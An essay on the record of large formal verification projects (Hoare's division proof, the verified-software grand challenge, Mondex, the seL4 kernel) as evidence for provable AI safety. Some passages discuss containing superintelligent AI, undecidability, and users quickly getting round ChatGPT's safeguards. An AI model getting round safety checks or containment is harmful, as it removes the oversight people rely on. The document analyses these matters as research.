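# The track record of large formal verification projects as evidence for provable AI safety

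## What a formal proof about software establishes

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification for every input the proof covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, and in this century a few teams have verified software that people use, including an operating-system kernel (seL4) and a compiler (CompCert). Since about 2023, some researchers have argued that people could control very capable AI systems by running only those that come with a proof of safety, and they cite the earlier projects as a sign that this is possible. How well those projects support the argument depends a good deal on what a proof about software establishes.

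### Testing and proving

Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. They usually can't test every input. A routine that divides one 32-bit whole number by another has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years to get through them. Testers therefore try only a sample, which can miss faults. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) cites studies in which tests ran the faulty code without exposing the fault, because it appeared only under conditions that no test created. A proof covers the untested inputs too, because it treats inputs as symbols rather than as specific numbers such as 17 and 5.

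In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare worked out a proof for a routine that finds the quotient q and remainder r of x divided by y by repeatedly subtracting y from x. All the variables are non-negative whole numbers.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3. The loop then stops because r is less than y, and the answer is 3 remainder 2.

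A specification in this style has a precondition, which must hold before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Hoare's precondition here is empty, so it allows any x and y. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y, which is what it means for q to be the quotient and r the remainder. The loop is hard to reason about because it may run any number of times. The proof therefore needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and stays true after each pass. Here x = r + y × q works, and the proof goes as follows.

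1. Before the loop, r equals x and q equals 0, so the invariant amounts to x = x + y × 0, which is true.
2. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a pass. The pass happens only if y ≤ r, so r − y is not negative. The new values are r − y and 1 + q, and (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q, which is still x.
3. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y. The invariant still holds, and the two facts together are the postcondition.

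That covers all 18 billion billion pairs. If y is 0, the condition 0 ≤ r is always true and subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged, so the loop runs forever.

The proof contains no mistake. Hoare said explicitly that his notation guarantees correct results only "provided that the program successfully terminates", and he called the theorem a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness. A program that never finishes never delivers a wrong answer, so it meets the specification. Termination is easy to prove once y > 0 is required, because each pass then lowers r by at least 1 and r cannot fall below 0. But someone has to think of requiring termination, and even careful rechecking of the original proof would not have prompted that.

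### From specification to running machine

In his talk *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Gerwin Klein (2016), one of the leaders of the seL4 proof, labelled the specification "what" and the code, or implementation, "how", and showed the proof as the link between them. On the next slide he added an asterisk and the words "conditions apply". Most of the remaining terms concern that link and those conditions.

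Hoare wrote his proof by hand, using twelve lines to prove five lines of program, and complained that it was "excessively tedious". Nobody could trust a human to check a hundred thousand such lines. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program in which a person or an AI model writes a proof. Its small core accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for provable AI safety, mentions a proof checker that takes up 300 lines of Python. This is attractive for AI because a user who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

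Formal proofs about software vary widely in strength. Many automatic tools can prove that a program never crashes, but a division routine that always returned 0 would satisfy that property. Functional correctness is much stronger. It means that the program does what its specification requires and nothing that the specification excludes. The developers of seL4 claim this for their kernel, and many narrower guarantees follow from it, such as the absence of buffer overflows, a security flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. June Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that engineers use the word "verified" for the whole range, from "no division by 0" upwards.

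A single postcondition is not enough for a large system, so engineers write an abstract version of the entire system and prove that the code refines it, meaning that the abstract version allows every behaviour of the code. Klein showed a fragment of one for a scheduler, the part of a kernel that decides which task runs next. The fragment permits a switch to any task that is ready, or to an idle task, and gives no rule for choosing. Real code needs a rule, and the refinement proof shows that every choice the code makes is a permitted one. Leaving the choice open keeps the proof manageable, but it also means that a scheduler that always idled would refine the same fragment.

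A proof rests on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proving. For the division routine, that includes a compiler that translates the loop faithfully, a processor that subtracts correctly, the proof checker, and the specification. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, some hand-written assembly code and the start-up code, among other things. It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about those assumptions before the checker.

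Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof is about a mathematical model of a system, and that whether the real machine matches the model is a separate, empirical question. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which an intruder alters one cell of memory by repeatedly accessing its neighbours. In most models, only a write to a cell can change it, so the attack can compromise the machine while the theorem remains true. On their account, a proof lets an evaluator set aside thousands of lines of code and study a much shorter list of assumptions. That is a large gain, but it falls well short of making a system "unhackable". Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages when they searched for "seL4" alongside that word and several like it.

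### The undecidability objection

An objection from computability theory would, if it worked, rule out provable AI safety. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Safety is such a property, so Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued, in a paper that drew wide press attention in 2021, that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine.

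*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reduces the argument to a two-line program. The first line runs some other program, harmless in itself, and the second calls an unsafe function, so the unsafe call happens exactly when the other program halts. A checker that could recognise unsafe behaviour in every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

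Undecidability rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers need a proof about only one program, and they get to write it. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, as CSER points out, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. One sentence was enough to show that the division routine halts when y > 0. Omohundro gave the same answer in the discussion under Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024): "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". Even *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), which applies Rice's theorem to AI, concludes that developers can build an unlimited number of systems with a proven property by starting from components that have it and combining them through operations that preserve it.

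The reply is logically sound, but it applies to software designed with a proof in mind. The National Academies committee notes that the method is hard to apply to existing code, and a trained neural network is code of that kind. Undecidability does not rule out verifying an ordinary network. Melo and colleagues observe that such a network always finishes its calculation, so one could in principle try every input. For a prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each, that would require about 10^240 trials.

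A newer version of the objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concedes that a proof can cover one fixed system. He then shows that no algorithm can determine, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. He acknowledges that this is Rice's theorem applied one level up. The earlier reply can be adapted in the same way, since designers could build a system that accepts only changes accompanied by a proof. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such schemes sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, and he is probably right that some sacrifice is necessary. CSER thought in 2021 that a highly capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, but AI coding agents now routinely write and run new programs, which makes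 the restriction look more limiting than it did. The theorems do not determine how limiting it would be in practice.

### What the two sides take from the record

Advocates of provable AI safety treat verified systems as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only code that carries a proof of compliance with safety rules. They cite seL4, an operating system that people built together with its proofs "with gargantuan effort", and expect AI to do the same work quickly and in bulk. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to bound the risk from an AI system by proof, relative to a mathematical model of its surroundings. They consider testing no substitute, noting that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT and users got round its safeguards within a day of release. If human labour was the main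 obstacle to such proofs, that obstacle is shrinking. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent produced a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, where a comparable one had taken months by hand.

To sceptics, the same systems are small programs that specialists spent years on. Klein, no sceptic himself, told a Royal Society meeting in 2016 that verification was "still too expensive", at two to three times the cost of good conventional embedded software, and Omohundro grants that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty. The complaint about narrowness is more serious, because cheaper proofs do not answer it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a model of the world only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches the world. A commenter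 under Dickson's essay notes that a programmer can specify that a program never drives two motors in opposite directions, which is the kind of property proved about kernels and compilers. Specifying that the program never sets off an unknown bug in a stranger's database server would require a description of every server it might reach, and specifying that it "causes no harm" poses a similar difficulty.

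Four measures make it possible to compare the cases and to see which reading each one favours:

- Cost, in person-years (the work one person does in a year) and in lines of proof per line of program, the proof-to-code ratio. For Hoare's division routine the ratio is 12 to 5, leaving out two lemmas that he proved separately.
- Scale, in lines of code that the proof covers. This can be a small fraction of the product that contains them.
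- What the engineers specified: functional correctness or something narrower, and with how large a trusted base.
- What failed afterwards, and where. Users, testers or a red team (a group hired to attack a system) may find a fault in the proved code, in the trusted hardware and software around it, or in the specification, as with y = 0. Faults in proved code would count against the method itself. The others bear on whether people can write down, and check, everything that a proof takes for granted.

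## Hoare's grand challenge and its target of a million verified lines

In 2003 Tony Hoare, who wrote the division proof, asked computer scientists to build a tool that would check ordinary programs by proof, and to try it on millions of lines of real code. He and a colleague later set a target of one million verified lines and a timetable for reaching it. This is one of the few forecasts about formal verification specific enough to score, and its deadline has passed.

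### The verifying compiler

The idea of a verifying compiler came from James King's 1969 doctoral thesis, *A Program Verifier*. Hoare (2004), in slides titled *The Verifying Compiler*, quotes King's dream of "a verifying compiler as an everyday tool" and his admission that his work was only a small first step.

An ordinary compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rejects a few kinds of mistake. A verifying compiler would also read assertions, which are statements that the programmer writes into the code about what must be true at each point, and would try to prove them. For the division routine, the programmer would supply the postcondition and the invariant, and the compiler would work out the three statements, called verification conditions, that Hoare had proved by hand. These contain only arithmetic and logic, so the compiler can pass them to an automatic prover. If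 the prover fails on one, the program or the assertion may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. A verified compiler, such as CompCert, is instead a compiler with a proof of its own correctness.

Researchers abandoned King's idea in the 1970s. Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* (2003) attributes this to the machines of the day, which could not support the proofs, and to manufacturers, who wrote their software in assembly code, kept it secret and sold it to a small market. By 2003 computers were far more powerful, provers were improving quickly, anyone could download open-source code to practise on, and computer viruses were costing billions.

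Hoare judged the project against seventeen criteria for a grand challenge, a category in which he included the moon landing and mapping the human genome. A grand challenge had to be testable at any time, divisible into intermediate goals, and useful even if the whole project failed, and it might take a thousand person-years. For the project to succeed, he said, a widely used set of programming tools would have to include a verifying compiler as standard. Researchers would also have to check millions of lines of open-source software for security and structural integrity (roughly, freedom from crashes), verify the critical parts more fully, and remove thousands of errors. In 2004 he added that verified programs should replace the versions in use and stay correct as people changed them.

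Hoare and Jayadev Misra, of the University of Texas, circulated a draft of *Verified Software* in July 2005. The published version (Hoare and Misra, 2008) set the challenge's target at one million lines of verified code. They wanted a public repository of hundreds of programs, each between 1,000 and 100,000 lines long, with machine-checked proofs. The work would take more than a thousand person-years, a little over half of it spent on verifying the programs and most of the rest on tools.

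The deadline for the challenge differs between documents. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) hoped to finish within fifty years of King's thesis and remarked that only fifteen years were left, which implies a deadline of about 2020. Hoare and Misra allowed five years for preparation and fifteen for the work, which implies 2025.

### The case against

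In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had argued that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, rework it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Publication alone isn't enough, since Kempe's published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They thought nobody would do this work for proofs about software, because such proofs are long and shallow. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of verification, a proof-to-code ratio of about 67. No one would read it, so anyone who believed it would be acting on faith.

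They also denied that success with small algorithms would carry over to large systems. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, while a production system's specification is often about as long as the system and changes daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line could invalidate a proof, and they saw no reason to think that the second proof would be easier than the first. They also worried that designers who believed a proof would leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not produce any.

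Leslie Lamport, who works on proofs about concurrent programs, replied to the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a later summary of the letter, he grants that the paper made excellent observations but objects that it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he concedes that there were quite a few of them. Omohundro has charged that the paper held the field back. It did discourage one reader, a computing manager at a Philadelphia company, who thanked the journal in another *Letter to the Editor* (Pomerantz, 1979) for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. But the paper appeared in May 1979, and by Hoare's account researchers had already given up on the verifying compiler in the 1970s for technical and commercial reasons, so the paper can hardly have caused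 that failure, though it may have delayed a revival.

The argument from social process now looks weak. A proof checker checks all 20,000 lines, so people need to agree only on the checker and the specification, which are much shorter. The argument about specifications is stronger, and Hoare and Misra conceded much of it. They wrote that some properties would cost too much to formalise, and that others would be so complicated that the formal version would be no more obviously correct than the program. They expected these problems to limit the verifier more than any shortfall in automation.

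Hoare (1996) admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that unreliable programs had not severely limited the size of software, although researchers in the 1970s had predicted they would. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that almost nobody had verified. One analysis reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of those to software errors.

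He credited strict management, heavy testing, debugging and deliberate over-engineering. Debugging puzzled him, because fixing bugs one at a time shouldn't clear a large program of them. His explanation was that some bugs cause failures right away and others hardly ever do, and programmers fix the first kind and live with the second. Suppose that users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each expected to recur only once in 5,000 years. Then about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors remain. Fixing every reported error would take a thousand years to remove 100,000, a fifth of the total, even if no fix introduced a new one.

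Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) objects that Hoare left out the human operators who keep such systems running. The word "operator" appears in Hoare's paper only before "error". His account also assumes that customers use software in stereotyped ways, which is a more serious limit when it is applied to security, because attackers look for the gentle bugs on purpose. In a blog post with the same title as Hoare's paper, the computer scientist John Regehr says he thinks the industry is stuck with releasing software and patching it, and that he knows of no better way out than full formal verification of security properties. By 2003 Hoare was also citing viruses that exploit buffer overflows as a reason to try verification again.

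### The programme and its pilots

Researchers organised around the challenge fairly quickly. In Britain, a committee chaired by Hoare received 109 proposals for grand challenges in 2002 and grouped them into seven themes, one of which included the verifying compiler. Researchers held workshops in the United States in 2004 and 2005, and an international conference in Zurich in October 2005. Not everyone in Zurich shared the enthusiasm for specifications, and Bertrand Meyer showed the audience a remark by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that a specification is "close to useless". *The Challenge of Software Verification* (Shankar, 2005) records doubts from an earlier workshop, including whether the goals were too ambitious and whether software was too diverse for a single programme.

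The project then became the Verified Software Initiative. Its manifesto, *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007), promised within fifteen years a comprehensive theory of programming, a set of tools that worked together on industrial software, and a collection of realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones. It said twice that the project might fail. The main scientific risk it named was that programs might vary too much for experience with one to transfer to the next. De Millo and colleagues had made a similar prediction.

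The researchers began with pilot projects. *Pilot Projects*, a page of the British challenge, GC6, specifies problems too complex for testing and code review to settle, yet simple enough for a dedicated team to finish in two or three years. Amir Pnueli, a leading figure in verification, had suggested the Linux kernel, but the group took up a more modest proposal from two NASA researchers, a small file system for flash memory on spacecraft. The other pilots included a heart pacemaker, a real-time scheduler of under 2,500 lines, an identity-checking station for the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft's hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one machine. The first pilot to start was Mondex, an electronic purse.

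### Mondex

Mondex was a smart card that held electronic cash. Once a bank had loaded the cash, it could be transferred directly from card to card, with no third party to check the transaction. Anyone who broke the security could in effect create money, so the card's developer, then part of the National Westminster Bank, aimed for ITSEC E6, the highest level of the European security standard of the time. That level required a formal proof that the design obeyed a security policy.

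The policy's two main requirements were that no transfer creates value and that all value is accounted for. These are hard to guarantee because a user can pull a card out of the reader halfway through a payment. If two purses hold 100 pounds between them and one sends 5 to the other, the purses briefly hold 95 while 5 is in transit. If the power fails then, the cards must log the 5 as lost, so that the total still comes to 100 and nobody can claim the money twice. The team proved that a concrete model with messages, sequence numbers and logs refines an abstract one in which a transfer either succeeds or visibly loses the money.

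*The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008) describes how the original team wrote the proof by hand in the 1990s, in more than 200 pages. The standard proof rules were too weak, so the team derived new ones in another 80 pages. The proof exposed an exploitable flaw in a minor protocol, and the developer changed the design. Two evaluators at the University of York then reviewed the formal documents line by line.

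In 2006 eight groups set out to redo the work by machine. Jones and Woodcock (2008), in an *Editorial*, summarise what five of them did with provers and model-checking tools:

| Team | Tool | Effort | Degree of automation | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramananandro | Alloy | – | Automatic search, for at most eight objects of each kind | Purses could hold inauthentic transaction details; a wrong case analysis in a proof; a mistake in one definition |
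| Haneberg and colleagues | KIV | One person-month | – | A small problem in the theory of refinement |
| Butler and Yadav | Event-B | Two weeks | Over 97% of 703 proof obligations | – |
| George and Haxthausen | RAISE and PVS | – | About half of the proofs | – |
| Freitas and Woodcock | Z/Eves | Eight weeks | – | Inauthentic purses; assumptions about finiteness; four missing properties; an undocumented assumption |

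A sixth team tested the specification on chosen scenarios and did not attempt a proof.

Mondex is an awkward case for De Millo and colleagues, because two experts did read a long, tedious verification line by line, and machine checking still found mistakes in it. The mistakes were not serious, and Freitas and Woodcock completed their proof with only a few very small changes to the original models.

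The pilot also showed that the original developers had been wrong to think that mechanising so large a proof would be too expensive. Freitas and Woodcock used a prover that had existed at the time, and estimated that mechanisation would have added about 10% to the effort.

The automation figures are harder to interpret. Butler and Yadav split the design into ten levels, which gave them many small, easy proofs, and they spent most of their remaining manual effort discovering invariants. George and Haxthausen used three levels and automated half of their proofs. A high percentage therefore partly reflects how a team divided the problem, and is little evidence of how much thinking the tool saved.

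None of this proved anything about the code on the original cards. ITSEC E6 requires a proof about the design but lets developers write the program by less formal methods, a step that the evaluators called the formal design gap. The proof also assumed that nobody could forge a message, which put the cryptography in the trusted base. Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless report that nobody found an error in any part of the system covered by the formal work. Hoare and Misra's definition requires executable programs, so the 1990s proof and its mechanised versions contribute no lines toward the million.

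### The score

*Verification Challenges* (Woodcock, 2019), a talk from September 2019, is the closest thing to a participant's verdict at the deadline. Woodcock lists the challenge's achievements as three awards for milestones in verified software, eleven conferences and 190,000 downloads of papers, but gives no count of verified lines. He also cites the £2.3 billion value of Britain's 2013 auction of mobile-phone spectrum, which was the subject of one pilot, but that is the value of the licences, not of the verification.

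Whether anyone reached a million verified lines depends heavily on how much must be proved and which lines are counted. Hoare and Misra recognised levels of verification from the absence of particular faults, such as buffer overflows, to total functional correctness. Misra notes in slides titled *Verified Software* that tools could already check a million lines of code for faults of that kind, so the target was within reach at the lowest level before the project began. At the highest level, the best-known results of the period, seL4 and CompCert, supply only a small part of a million lines. In their list of frequently asked questions, Hoare and Misra promise a million lines of executable code *plus* specifications and other documents, but in his slides Misra counts the specifications, design documents and assertions towards the million.

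Misra's railway figures fall between these extremes. Engineers developed the control software for line 14 of the Paris Metro and for a shuttle at Roissy airport with the B method, refining a specification step by step into code and proving each step. The two systems had 86,000 and 158,000 lines, together nearly a quarter of the target, and Hoare and Misra's rules allowed code from earlier critical projects. The proofs that needed a person took under twelve person-months in total. Misra's rule of thumb was one proof for every three lines, with 5% done manually at a rate of 350 per person-month. A million lines would therefore need about 333,000 proofs, some 16,700 of them manual, or roughly four person-years of work. Hoare and Misra budgeted more than a hundred times as much work for verifying their repository. Part of the gap may reflect the variety of programs they wanted. The railway figures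 also exclude the work of writing specifications and models, and they come from code that engineers designed to be proved.

On a strict count, which includes only varied programs proved functionally correct, the known results fell well short of a million lines in 2020. All the project's deadlines have now passed, and this assessment of the period is unlikely to change. The total could still grow because AI models have begun to write proofs in bulk.

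Automation did better. Hoare and Misra expected tools to fail at first on perhaps 5% of verification conditions, and both Event-B on Mondex and the B method at Roissy beat that figure. VCC, Microsoft's tool for verifying its hypervisor, used no manual proofs. Programmers guided it only through annotations in the code, and an automatic prover called Z3 did the proofs. By 2020, tools had largely automated the checking of verification conditions, but specialists still did the more creative work, such as inventing annotations. AI models have since started to take over some of that work.

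Ordinary programmers did not adopt proof. Regehr writes that correctness proofs have not entered mainstream practice "at all", although programmers widely use lighter tools that detect shallow errors. Woodcock's list of organisations using formal methods grew from nine examples for 2002 to about fifty for 2019, including Amazon, Apple and Facebook. But those firms employ specialists, and "using formal methods" can mean much less than proving a program correct. Hoare had wanted a verifier to be a standard feature of everyday programming tools. The lighter analysers are close to being standard, but verifiers for functional correctness are not, and there is little sign that programmers who write no proofs themselves have changed their habits since.

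The challenge had its worst results with legacy code, meaning code written without verification in mind. Hoare had made such code both the main test and the main risk. He warned that many proofs would fail because of an unstated precondition rather than a real error, and that the long-term answer might be to discard the old code and start again. The most direct attempt was to verify the hypervisor, which Microsoft had written for speed in 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly. In 2019 Woodcock still described it as a target and reported no finished proof. Most of the successes came from projects in which engineers designed the program and its proof together. In 2025 the National Academies committee judged that formal methods are hard to apply to existing code, which suggests that the difficulty had not eased much.

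Woodcock concluded that such a project needs leaders who run it as their day job, industrial partners who know they want help, and more time. He was planning for another fifteen years. He chose machines that act in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars, as the next major problem, and the first advance he asked for was better mathematical models of their physical parts.

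## The seL4 microkernel: what was proved and what it cost

seL4 is the best-known result of designing a program and its proof together. It is an operating-system kernel that a team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, designed and proved functionally correct between 2005 and 2009. The team went on to prove security properties and recorded its costs in unusual detail, so much of what anyone knows about the price of a large software proof comes from this one project.

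### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware does not restrict it. A bug there can corrupt any program on the machine, and no other software can contain the damage. Conventional kernels, such as Linux, run device drivers, file systems and network code in this mode. A microkernel does only the work that needs privilege and leaves the rest to ordinary programs, which it keeps apart from one another.

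seL4 provides threads (the tasks that take turns on the processor), separate memory for each program, message passing, delivery of interrupts, and access control. A program can act on something, such as a page of memory or another thread, only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the actions allowed on it. A faulty driver with no capability for another program's memory cannot change that memory.

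Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2010) that the kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Despite its small size, the kernel is complex because its parts depend heavily on one another. Klein says in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010) that microkernels typically lack modularity and strong internal abstractions, two properties that help proofs scale.

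To make the proof easier, the team simplified the design wherever this would not slow the kernel much. It verified only a single-processor version. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for them at a few chosen points, so a proof about one kernel function does not have to allow for another starting partway through. User programs control how memory is divided, so the team had to prove only that the kernel carries out their instructions safely. Most system calls check their arguments before changing anything, then perform an action that cannot fail. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including goto statements and calls through function pointers.

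Earlier projects had sacrificed speed to make proof possible. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), the fullest account of the seL4 work, reports that simplifications made a UCLA kernel of the 1970s about ten times slower, and that the later Verisoft project accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times. seL4 performs about as well as other fast kernels of the same family.

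### The chain of proofs

The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel and linked them by proof in Isabelle. The first, the abstract specification, describes what each call does. The second, the executable specification, also describes how it does it, including all the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code.

The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. Kernel designers could run real programs on the prototype in a simulator, and a tool translated it into Isabelle for the proof. The team then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell programs need a run-time system much bigger than the kernel. Nobody has to trust either translation, because the final theorem links the C code to the abstract specification and does not involve the Haskell program.

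The proof that the C code refines the abstract specification has two main steps. One shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the other shows that the C code refines the executable one. For each step, the team used forward simulation, which relies on a relation R that pairs a detailed state with an abstract state describing the same situation. If R pairs the detailed state s with the abstract state σ, and the detailed system can move from s to s′, the team must show that the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every possible move, and the two systems start in paired states, then every run of the detailed system matches one that the abstract system allows.

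The scheduler is a convenient example. Where the abstract specification leaves the choice of thread open, the executable specification prescribes a search, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
for each priority, from highest to lowest
    for each thread in the queue for that priority
        if the thread is ready, switch to it and stop
        otherwise remove it from the queue
if the search found no thread, switch to idle
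```

Suppose threads A and B are both ready, with priorities 3 and 7. Thread C also has priority 7 and is first in the queue for that priority, but it is waiting for a message. The search starts with queue 7, removes C, finds B and switches to it. The abstract specification permits a switch to A, B or the idle thread, so it can also switch to B. Here R requires the two levels to agree on which thread is running and which threads are ready, and after the switch they do. The abstract specification has no queues, so it needs no step to match the removal of C.

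The executable specification requires the scheduler to switch to the highest-priority ready thread, which rules out a scheduler that always idles. The team proved that the C code also refines this specification, so the real scheduler follows the priority rule.

The example assumes that the queues are well formed, and most of the work went into proving facts of that kind. In C, a queue is a linked list, and the search is safe only if every link leads to a real thread. The team had to prove that this stays true through every kernel call, including calls unrelated to scheduling, because any of them might overwrite a link by accident. The team proved more than 150 such invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. The hardest ones concern deletion. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to it. Searching all of memory would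 take too long, so the code compares two pointers, and the proof that this is enough relies on a long chain of invariants.

If the assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. This is true whatever the programs running on it do, because the model allows them to do anything, including attack the kernel.

The work also exposed many mistakes. In the first step, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them to correct errors such as missing checks on user input. Tests and student projects had already found 16 bugs in the C code, and the second step found another 144. Most were typing slips or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller on Arm chips returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel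 or opened a security hole.

The 2009 theorem was about C code, so the compiler still had to be trusted. The team first tried compiling the verified kernel with CompCert, a verified compiler, but the kernel crashed. The scripts that link the compiled code relied on behavior of GCC, the usual compiler, that the C standard does not guarantee. This was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem also assumes that programs strictly obey the C standard, which kernels deliberately violate in places.

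The team then developed a tool that checks GCC's output. It translates the machine code into logic, using a model of the Arm processor that researchers at Cambridge had tested against real chips. It then uses automatic provers to show that each compiled function refines its C original. At a modest level of compiler optimisation, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that handle the hardware directly. At the level normally used for the kernel, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The modest level typically makes system calls 15 to 25% slower. The result depends on the checking tool and two automatic provers as well as Isabelle, but these are still much less to trust than a whole compiler.

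### Integrity and confidentiality

A correct kernel is secure only if its specification describes a secure kernel, and the abstract specification is too long and detailed for anyone to confirm this by reading it. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the code.

Integrity means that no program can change anything without permission. A policy sets out the permissions in a diagram, with a label for each program or group of programs and arrows showing what each may do to the others. The team proved that an untrusted program can change only what the policy allows and cannot gain more authority than the policy gives it. The proof took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the same thing directly on the C code would have taken at least ten times the effort.

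Confidentiality is harder to define because reading data does not change it. Detecting a leak therefore requires comparing two runs. Suppose program Q is running and the policy lets it send information to program P. The two runs start from machine states in which P and Q are identical but everything else may differ, including a third program's secrets. If P can tell the results apart after the kernel takes one step from each state, P has received information that the policy forbids. The team proved that this never happens, within the limits of its model.

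Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. If a specification lets the kernel set some visible value to either 0 or 1, code that chooses between them according to a secret refines the specification but leaks the secret. Such free choices had made the functional proof manageable, but they obstructed the confidentiality proof. The team spent 18.5 person-months on writing a version of the specification without these choices and repairing the earlier proofs, 1.8 on a new scheduler that gives each group of programs a fixed turn, and 20.4 on the confidentiality proof itself.

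Users also have to accept restrictions to get the guarantee. They must switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers have to poll their devices. Until June 2026 they also had to fix the schedule when they built the kernel and could not change it while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company that members of the team founded in 2021 to continue the proofs, says that the fixed schedule made information-flow control hard to use. The company has now delivered and verified a scheduler that can load different schedules while the system runs.

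### What the work cost

Klein and colleagues break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement (executable to abstract) | 8 |
| Second refinement (C to executable) | 3 |
| Proof of an optimised path for messages | 0.4 |
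| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Check of the machine code | 2 |
| Model of how systems distribute capabilities | 2 |

The first five rows, which cover the kernel and its functional correctness, come to 22.7 person-years. All nine come to about 31.

Other totals circulate, and most count different work. The figure of 11 person-years covers only the two refinement proofs, and the figure of 20 adds the tools and specifications. The figure of 25 is older. Klein said in 2010 that it covered the whole project, including exploratory work and models the team later did not use, and he put the kernel proof itself at about 12 person-years. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also gives 25. Toby Murray (2015), who worked on the security proofs, told the project's mailing list that the 2014 article should now be the authority. He was responding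 to a claim that verified software costs 25 times as much as software with no quality control at all, and he could see how someone might get that ratio by comparing 25 person-years with the one year it might take to write an unverified kernel.

Sources give two figures even for the effort of building the unverified kernel. The 2010 article gives about 30 person-months (2.5 person-years) because it includes the four months spent on the abstract specification, which the other figure leaves out.

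In 2009, the functional correctness proof was 200,000 lines long, including its libraries. It covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel. The proof was therefore about 23 times as long as the whole kernel and 27 times as long as the verified part. De Millo and colleagues had imagined a much higher ratio, but they were right that nobody would read such a proof. Klein writes that the proof was too large for any one member of the team to keep in mind, and much too large to check by hand.

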